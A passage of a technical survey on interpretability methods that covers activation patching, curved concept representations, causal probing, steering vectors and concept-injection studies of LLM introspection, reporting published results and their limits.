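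In trained models, they found that single-site patching gives weak evidence of joint effects rather than none. They analyzed 185 runs on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with each run using a pair of attention layers. Patching the first layer produced states scattered around the fitted line, so single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic term. But in 171 runs, the mean square of $g$ was more than ten times larger on jointly patched states than on singly patched ones. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher for $g$ than for 95% of random cubic terms.

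The result shows that an interaction of this form would be hard to notice, but it doesn't show that the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, many runs share prompts, and the analysis represents each layer's output with a single number. The comparison also depends on the range of the patched values. When the joint patches covered a narrower range than the single ones, joint patching seemed to constrain at least one term less than single patching did in 105 of the 185 runs, but when the ranges matched, this happened in only 9 runs.

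### The four-point test

A researcher can measure such an interaction directly by running the missing combinations. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's original output on the base input. Kadu and colleagues define

$$T(u, v) = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).$$

This is zero if replacing B's output has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example above, with A set to 3 and B to 5, the first mechanism gives $8 - 4 - 6 + 2 = 0$ and the second gives $12 - 0 - 6 + 2 = 8$. Single-site patching supplies $Y(0, v)$ and $Y(0, 0)$. The other two terms require the experimenter to change A and fix B's output at the same time.

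Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a well-known connection in GPT-2 small, from the heads that steer the name movers to the name movers. They combined four steering heads with three name movers on three prompts. The output varied enough to analyze in 31 of the 36 cases, and they tested 256 joint states in each of those. In the median case, the root mean square of $T$ was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Some individual states deviated more, and the largest deviation within a case had a median of 17.4%. So for these heads, changing a steering head had little effect, on average, on what single-site patching measured.

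They then repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight other templates, with criteria registered in advance. In every template, the median was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's measured effects. Neither limit was very demanding. The first was more than ten times the value found in the exploratory experiment, and the second compares $T$ with a range that was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment. The new medians were 0.52–0.88% of the range, somewhat higher than the earlier 0.43%. If the range for the new prompts is also about 6.5 times the typical effect, these medians are about 3–6% of the typical effect.

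A further criterion compared these results with those for four early heads with no known role in the task. Kadu and colleagues could not evaluate it because most of the early heads' values were too close to numerical noise. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so they still call the overall result exploratory. The replication nevertheless supports the claim that the interaction is small, because the missing comparison addressed a different question, whether the known connection has a larger interaction than unrelated heads do.

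A more serious limit is that the test only measures how the later layers combine the two heads' outputs. Steering heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and therefore what they write. The test excludes this route because it fixes the name mover's output. Its result is therefore compatible with the interaction of −2.281 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for name mover 9.9, where the whole input changed and every other component could respond.

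The small result also could not have been inferred from single-site data. A cubic model that Kadu and colleagues fitted to those data predicted $T$ with a median error of 7.45 logits, while always predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. Measuring $T$ takes only two additional runs for each tested state, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a small value for one pair is little evidence about the others.

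## What is lost when a concept is treated as one straight direction

Researchers who edit a concept instead of a component usually assume that the concept is a direction. On this view a state is a sum,

$$h = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots,$$

where each $d$ is the direction of one concept and each $a$ is how much of that concept is present. Adding $\alpha d_1$ then changes $a_1$ and nothing else. The assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis, and it can fail in two ways. The values of a concept may not lie along a straight line, or moving along the line may change other concepts too.

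### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51°, Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and between 1.15 and 1.22 from the other three days, so it does not represent any particular day.

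A vector computed from one pair of days also fails on others. Adding the difference between Thursday and Monday to the state for Friday should give Monday, three days later. Instead, it gives a point 2.8 times the circle's radius from the center, in exactly the opposite direction from Monday. The usual way to compute a steering vector, averaging the differences, does not help. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the starting point, so their average is zero. A rotation by 51° would move every day to the next one.

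In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for the days of the week form a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the researchers averaged the states at layer 28 for each answer to questions like "What is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. The model's most probable answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the line. In some of the experiments, unrelated words together became more probable than any single answer near the middle of the line.

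Outputs along the straight line were further from the model's natural ones than outputs along the curve. The average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for people's ages. Across four such tasks, outputs along the line were on average 2.8 times as far away. However, both paths start and end at the same two states, so someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday loses nothing by taking the straight line. The shape matters when researchers use intermediate strengths or reuse a vector on other inputs.

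A model may not use a curve in its states to compute. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same model answers such questions. If it rotated a day or month around its circle, the circle should be present where the model combines the starting point with the number to be added. They located this step at the last token in layer 18, but could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token before layers 22–25.

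Llama instead adds ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of a month question into a prompt for plain addition, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. They found the patched subspaces with DAS, which can inflate an effect, but trained them on each task separately. The transfer from months to sums is more convincing because the training did not reward it. Steering around the weekday circle at layer 28 probably changes an answer the model has already computed.

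### A change of mean that also changes the spread

Moving a model's internal state in a straight line can change a second quantity that the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution that produced the list. The researchers could therefore compare the model's internal state with the distribution's known mean and standard deviation.

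In one experiment, researchers took a model's average final-layer states for lists of numbers with means of 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Adding half the difference between these averages to a state for 300 should give predictions with a mean of 500 and leave their standard deviation at 100. The mean reached 500, but the standard deviation became much larger, so the edit had also made the model less certain. Moving the state along a curve through the average states for intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. An experimenter who checked only the mean would have judged both edits equally successful.

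High probe accuracy would not have revealed that the representation is curved. Linear probes distinguished nine different means with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, because the relevant direction gradually changes. Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering along a path that passes smoothly from one probe's direction to the next. This preserved the spread better than steering along a single probe direction, but only over part of the range, roughly from 300 to 500.

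These experiments cover numbers, dates, letters and a few artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the order of the values in advance and could fit a curve through them. It is less clear what curve would fit refusal or flattery, or whether one exists. For such concepts, an experimenter may instead need a learned model of the network's natural states.

### Codes that use length instead of direction

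Some networks store several values along the same direction at different magnitudes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep a single running state. The researchers describe the resulting code as an onion because the network recovers the sequence by removing one layer after another.

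Here is a simplified version with two symbols, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds them up. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

The largest entry shows that the first symbol is A. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, so the second symbol is B. Subtracting $(0, 0.1)$ leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so the third is A.

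No direction in this state belongs to the second symbol alone. If a researcher replaces the first coordinate with that of $(0.1, 1.01)$, the state for B, A, B, the result is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which does not encode any sequence of three symbols. The size of an edit determines which position changes, so changing only the second symbol from B to A requires adding $0.1 \cdot (A - B)$, which gives $(1.11, 0)$, the state for A, A, A.

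Csordás and colleagues compared trained edits of both kinds in networks of different sizes. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after an edit.

| Units in the state | A separate subspace for each position | A scaled edit for each position |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks repeated 95–97% of the sequences correctly, so the linear edits missed information that these networks had stored.

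The last two rows are evidence against distrusting linear edits in general, since the large networks did keep each position in its own subspace. Scaled edits also worked on these networks, even though their code is linear. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a scaled edit can imitate how the large networks store symbols, so its success is not enough to identify an onion code. The case for an onion code in the small networks also rests on the failure of linear edits and on how the networks gradually reduce the weight of each new symbol. The researchers did not test whether transformers learn onion codes.

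### Where straight edits and single neurons work

Many concepts in interpretability experiments have only two values, such as singular and plural. The average states for two values always lie on a straight line, so the problem of intermediate values does not arise. A short stretch of a curve is also nearly straight. These two facts may explain why linear edits often work even if many concepts have a more complicated shape.

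Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, that perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers alike. The neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster handles one repeating property of the sum. A period of 2, for example, distinguishes odd from even, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. Together with the earlier finding that computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders, this suggests that some neurons have one main function, although the usual view, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

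Whether a neuron has one function depends partly on how we describe what it responds to. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one function if the concept is mammals and two if it is species. Similarly, we could describe a neuron that responds to 4, 14 and 24 as mixing three numbers or as detecting a final digit. Even when a neuron has one function, the concept it helps encode may not lie along a straight line. For example, each neuron in Llama's addition clusters writes mainly to one plane, where the sums form a circle.

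### Using a probe to change a concept

Causal probing tests whether a model uses a concept that a probe can decode. The researcher trains a probe on the states at some layer, uses it to change the concept in a state, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If the model's answer depends on the concept, the answer should change.

Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an early form, amnesic probing, in 2020. They removed a concept and checked whether the model's predictions changed. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the direction that the probe reads, and repeats this with a new probe. In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues proposed AlterRep, which uses the same kind of probes to replace the concept's value with another. For a single direction $w$ of length one and a boundary at zero, the two edits are roughly

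$$\tilde h_{\text{remove}} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{replace}} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w + a\,w,$$

where the sign of $a$ determines the new value. Other researchers used nonlinear probes and changed the state step by step until the probe predicted the desired value.

All of these methods depend on the probe having learned the right concept. Suppose a state records the grammatical number of a sentence's subject along $u$ and that of another noun along $v$, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. If the two nouns usually agree in the training sentences, the probe for the subject may rely on both and learn $w = 0.8u + 0.6v$. Removing $w$ then changes what the state records about both nouns.

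| Sentence begins | Subject and other noun before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| "The boy with the key" | 1 and 1 | −0.12 and 0.16 |
| "The boy with the keys" | 1 and −1 | 0.84 and −1.12 |

The edit removes almost all the information about both nouns in the first sentence, but leaves most of the information about the subject intact in the second. Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised this kind of objection in 2022, arguing that much of the effect of removing a concept could come from damage to correlated concepts.

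### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how fully an edit changes the target concept (completeness) and how little it changes another concept (selectivity). They train a second set of probes, called validation probes, on separate data in which the two concepts are independent.

For concepts with two values, the formulas are simple. If $p$ is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value after a replacement, completeness is $C = p$. After a removal, the probe should have no preference, so $C = 1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $p$ is now the probability of either value. If the probability for the other concept changes from $q$ to $q'$, selectivity is

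$$S = 1 - \frac{|q' - q|}{\max(q,\ 1 - q)}.$$

The denominator is the largest change possible from the starting point. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability of a plural subject from 0.02 to 0.9, but lowers the probability that the other noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.5. Then completeness is $C = 0.9$, selectivity is $S = 1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$ and reliability is $R = 0.74$. Leaving the state unchanged would give a perfect selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0.02, and therefore a reliability of only 0.04.

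### Removing a concept or replacing it

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia with a missing verb, such as "The boy with the keys … the door". Whether the verb is singular or plural should depend on the subject ("boy"), not on the noun just before the verb ("keys"). These are the scores in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
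|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP are the most informative pair to compare because they used the same probes in this experiment. AlterRep replaced the subject's number far more completely than INLP removed it, but did slightly more damage to the other noun. AlterRep also had the strongest effect on BERT's answers. At most strengths, it made BERT choose the wrong verb in nearly every sentence, although BERT normally gets 98.6% right.

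Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has a more basic problem. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a sentence that corresponds to the edited state, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probe has therefore never been trained on anything like a state without number, and its outputs for such states may be unreliable.

This also makes the low completeness of removal hard to interpret. A score of 0.33 means that the probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of 0.83 on average. If it assigned "singular" that probability in every sentence, its output would carry no information about the subject, but completeness would still be only about a third. So the scores show that removal does not produce a neutral state, at least as measured by the probe, but they do not establish how much information about the concept survives.

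The most reliable method also varied by layer, with the nonlinear methods best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. No method was reliable in every layer, so a weak effect in one layer could mean that the edit was poor rather than that the model does not use the concept.

### Newer methods and larger models

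*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It also introduced HDMI, a method that needs no probe. HDMI changes the state to raise the logit of a chosen word, such as "are", and lower that of its competitor, such as "is". These are the results on sentences from the same Wikipedia collection.

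| Method | Completeness, Llama | Selectivity, Llama | Reliability, Llama | Reliability, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Linear replacement again did better than the nonlinear methods in the larger model, but not in Pythia. On some of the other tasks, the probes for Pythia were only about 70% accurate at first, which put every method except HDMI at a disadvantage. The ranking also varied in Llama, where FGSM had a reliability of 0.96 and HDMI only 0.63 on one task about sentence structure. Khorasani and colleagues did not test removal methods, so it is still unknown whether replacement is also more reliable than removal in larger models.

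HDMI is a better editing tool than a test of what the model uses. In the last layer, where most of the experiments took place, a word's logit is its output vector multiplied by the state, plus a constant. The method therefore moves the state along one fixed direction,

$$d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}},$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the output vectors of the two words. A large enough move along $d$ will make "are" more probable regardless of how the model normally chooses the verb. The high completeness shows that a probe for the subject's number responds to the same move. This is not surprising, because the last state before the verb has to contain the information that selects the verb.

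Selectivity is also limited in both studies because it covers only one other concept, so a high score rules out only one of many possible side effects. An edit that leaves the number of a nearby noun intact may still change the tense, the topic or the model's confidence.

### How large an effective steering vector is

A steering vector may have to be far larger than any change the model makes on its own during the same task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured this for function vectors, which summarize a task by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. The experiment used two kinds of prompt, correct and shuffled. For English-to-Spanish translation, the correct prompt contained ten pairs such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new English word. The shuffled prompt contained the same words paired wrongly, so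 "dog" might go with "gato".

The researchers then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt by changing the state of its last token. As a reference, they replaced this state with the one from the correct prompt at a chosen layer and every later layer, which gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows the other effects as a share of this replacement's effect. The task was translation for Llama and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen.

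| Change to the last token's state | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random vector of the same usual size | 0.175 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |

The natural change is the difference between the states on the shuffled and correct prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. Steering vectors scaled to the natural size had almost no effect. The effective ones had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, respectively, which is 77 and 26 times the natural size.

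The two failures in the table are closely related, because a vector of the same length was unlikely to have an effect at a layer where even the correct prompt's own state had none. The model can still read the wrong pairs at earlier positions, so it probably gets most of its task information in later layers or from other tokens. In this situation, Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against taking a learned effect as evidence that the model uses a site.

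The factors of 77 and 26 may not be typical. Shih and colleagues examined one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The two prompts also contain the same words, so the natural change between them is small. The vectors might look less extreme compared with the variation between unrelated texts. Feucht and colleagues also needed unusually large edits to steer Llama's sums through their repeating components. They made those components ten times as large as the model normally does.

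Length alone does not explain why the vectors work, either. In Llama, the four other directions of the same length had little or no positive effect. In Qwen, however, three related directions, including one for a different task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, slightly larger than the intended vector's. An experimenter who tested only the intended vector in Qwen might have credited it with a special role it does not have.

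### An edit that the model computes with

Shih and colleagues also found a linear edit that passes a much stricter test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit inside the model but left the written text as it was.

Suppose the edit changes the bit from 0 to 1. A model that computes from the edited value should then write 0 if the next move flips the bit and 1 if the move leaves it alone. A vector that only made the model more likely to write 0 would give the same answer in both cases.

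The model used the edited bit in its computation in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank elsewhere in the state. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. The edit was the difference between two average states within a 16-dimensional subspace, and one or two dimensions were enough for the full effect. Straight directions can therefore carry a value that the model later uses, although the researchers had trained this model to write that value down.

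Steering the same model with a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the function vector changed the state by more than twice as much, and only 6–13% of that change's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. From the outputs alone, one could easily have assumed that both edits changed the same thing.

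Successful steering is good evidence that a vector can control an output, but weak evidence that the model normally uses that vector's direction to produce it. The evidence is stronger if an edit of natural size also works and later steps compute correctly from the new value. The size of the edit is more informative than whether any prompt could produce exactly the steered state. However, an edit of natural size can fail even when the direction plays a part, because the model may store the same information in several places.

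## Injected concepts as evidence that models can observe their own states

Since 2025, researchers have also used steering to test whether a language model can report a change to its own state. They add a vector while the model reads a fixed text and then ask it about the change. An artificial change is useful because the experimenter knows exactly what it is, and the text contains no clues about it.

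### The original experiments with Claude

Lindsey calls this method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025). For each of 50 random words, he gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the model's state at one layer just before it answered, and subtracted the average state for other words. In a different prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector from the subtraction at the same layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" in this prompt to the end of the model's answer.

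Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as successful if it was coherent and claimed a detection before naming the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway, and could then infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favorable injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It reported no detections in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones often made the model talk about the concept without recognizing anything odd. Sometimes it denied an injection but mentioned the concept in the same answer, as when it answered after an injection of "ocean" that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors led to detections in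 only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

The explanation in the prompt was important. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails in these experiments, that it may invent the other details in its answers, and that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. He also calls the setting unnatural and says it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary conditions. His definition of introspective awareness requires that a report come from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. He acknowledges that he did not directly show that the model's reports meet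 this requirement.

### A general drift towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, used a similar control on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but measured logits instead of answers. For each question they calculated

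$$\Delta = \big[\text{logit(yes)} - \text{logit(no)}\big]_{\text{injected}} - \big[\text{logit(yes)} - \text{logit(no)}\big]_{\text{not injected}}.$$

Researchers compared how much injecting a concept shifted the model's yes-or-no answers to a question about an injected thought and to unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.006 logits. In this model, the general drift in answers explains the whole effect on yes-or-no answers about injected thoughts.

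Measuring logits makes the control much stricter. Suppose an injection raises "yes" relative to "no" by 4 logits on every question. If "yes" starts 3 logits below "no" on the question about injected thoughts, its probability rises from 5% to 73%. If it starts 12 logits below on the question about the Moon, its probability stays below 0.1%. A control that counts only answers would miss this general shift toward "yes", so Claude's success on such a control is weaker evidence than it seems.

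The evidence against a general drift toward "yes" is better in large open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, read predictions from the intermediate layers of Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections lowered the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" on simple factual questions. On the question about injected thoughts, they often raised this ratio by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no".

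Hahami and colleagues also designed a test whose results a drift towards "yes" cannot affect. They injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, Llama 3B chose correctly about 65% of the time and Llama 8B about 88%, compared with 20% from guessing. But these figures depend heavily on the setting. In a version with ten sentences, Llama 8B averaged only 16.8% across layers and strengths, not far above the chance level of 10%.

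### Detecting an anomaly without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the original experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

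The wrong names had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection does not depend on the concept's content. On their account, the models detect an anomaly and then guess, and they name the right concept only because steering makes them more likely to mention it. The researchers also tested placing the concept's name in the model's earlier reply. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen named the concept correctly 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection 11.4 points more often.

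They also kept the wording of the experiment but asked about things that could not be true. With injections at layer 30, where Qwen's detection rate was highest, the model claimed that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that a politician was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than either, but the experiment's framing may account for a substantial part of it.

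Other evidence suggests that when a model correctly names an injected concept, this is not always a side effect of steering. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process both images and text. They injected concepts while Gemma 3 27B was processing a blank gray image. With the same injection, the model named the concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. This comparison is not conclusive, because steering can have different effects under different prompts. None of the other models showed the same advantage.

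### Thoughts that come from the prompt

In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial with an unusual state is also a trial with an injection. The model could therefore be answering "yes" because it detects that someone changed its activations, or only because it detects something unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separate the two by adding what they call gaslight trials, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it, but nobody injects anything.

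When the models could only choose between an injection and nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of the gaslight trials but in only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also often mistook the prompt for an injection. Singh and colleagues then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings they tried:

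| What the researchers did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injection | Answer: prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain the models' reports, though they do not conclude that the models lack introspection.

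In the bottom row of the table, the manipulation is visible in the prompt, so a model can recognize it without access to its own states, yet Llama answered correctly in only 27.7% of cases. A model that fails at this may do badly on injections for reasons unrelated to introspection. The two-answer version has a similar problem, because a model that claims to detect a thought about the concept is also obeying the instruction to mention it. Gemma's detection rate was 10.9%, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got 44.7% from the same model with another prompt and layer, so the experiment may have missed the conditions in which Gemma detects injections best.

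Even so, the objection to the original design holds, because comparing trials with and without injections cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It is unknown whether Claude would also confuse them. Singh and colleagues could not test the original model because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to it, and the other critics also used open models.

### Injections that end before the question

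An injection that continues during the answer could affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) therefore injected concepts only while Qwen2.5 Coder 32B processed an earlier message and a fixed reply, and removed the vector before asking about it. The model could still attend to the stored states from the earlier turn, but because the reply was fixed, it had no words of its own written under steering to read.

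With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's report and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and injections had almost none on factual questions with clear answers.

The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favorable of 24 prompts, it correctly chose "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to count against the view that detection is insensitive to content. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the design does not clearly distinguish whether the model recognizes a concept or is steered towards its name.

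Other results make the evidence less clear. Injections also shifted the model's answers to questions it answered unreliably, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the one for the question about injections. We would expect this if part of the effect were a drift that shows only when the model is uncertain. The model also did about equally well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made. The effect of the document does not generalize well, since it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama 3.3 70B.

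### The components behind the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. It uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP layer with a large set of features. Some features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates.

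Resetting the gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary runs produced detections in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin by claiming a detection, resetting the gates reduced its rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are largely separate.

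Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that promotes "yes". If it did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger a detection. They took the differences between pairs of easily detected concepts and injected each difference and its opposite. Both triggered detections in 23.3% of the pairs, so a single direction cannot fully explain detection.

A second study, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a similar division between attention heads. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters which position it was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own words as evidence. One group of 32 heads mainly determined whether a model reported a position at all, and one or two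 later heads mainly determined which position it reported. When the researchers patched in the first group's activations from an injection at one position and the later heads' activations from an injection at another, the models named the later heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the first group's in 3–5%. The reports were still far from reliable, since Llama 3.1 8B named a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

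These studies make it hard to dismiss detection as a bias towards "yes", but they do not settle whether it is introspection. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeds a certain length. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the state, but the rule would not represent the state as a state. The gates in Gemma are more complicated than this rule but could be doing the same kind of job. Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change by a route that does not pass through the model's written output, and is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. The dispute is therefore partly about what "introspection" should mean.

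Detecting an injection may also be fairly easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors four times as long as a typical state into one of nine sentences. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a linear probe on a later state identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). The probe was right in 37.2% of trials even when the network had random weights. An injection thus leaves a trace that a simple probe can read even if the model has not learned to monitor its states.

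By the end of pretraining, the model identified the sentence in 89.6% of trials. Half of the vectors were random directions, so its accuracy on those must have been at least 79%. The model can evidently make this kind of report even when the injected vector doesn't represent a meaningful concept.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. In a related OLMo model, this ability appeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The tasks differ, but pretraining may make the trace available, and preference training may teach the model to use it in a yes-or-no answer.

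### From unusual states to ordinary ones

The experiments support the claim that some large changes to a model's state can affect what it reports about itself, without the model having to read its own written output. They provide much less evidence that a model can tell one ordinary state from another. Steering moves states outside the range that real inputs produce, and a mechanism that responds to such shifts might not distinguish states within that range. In Gemma, for instance, the gates are most active when there is no injection and the model's default answer is "no".

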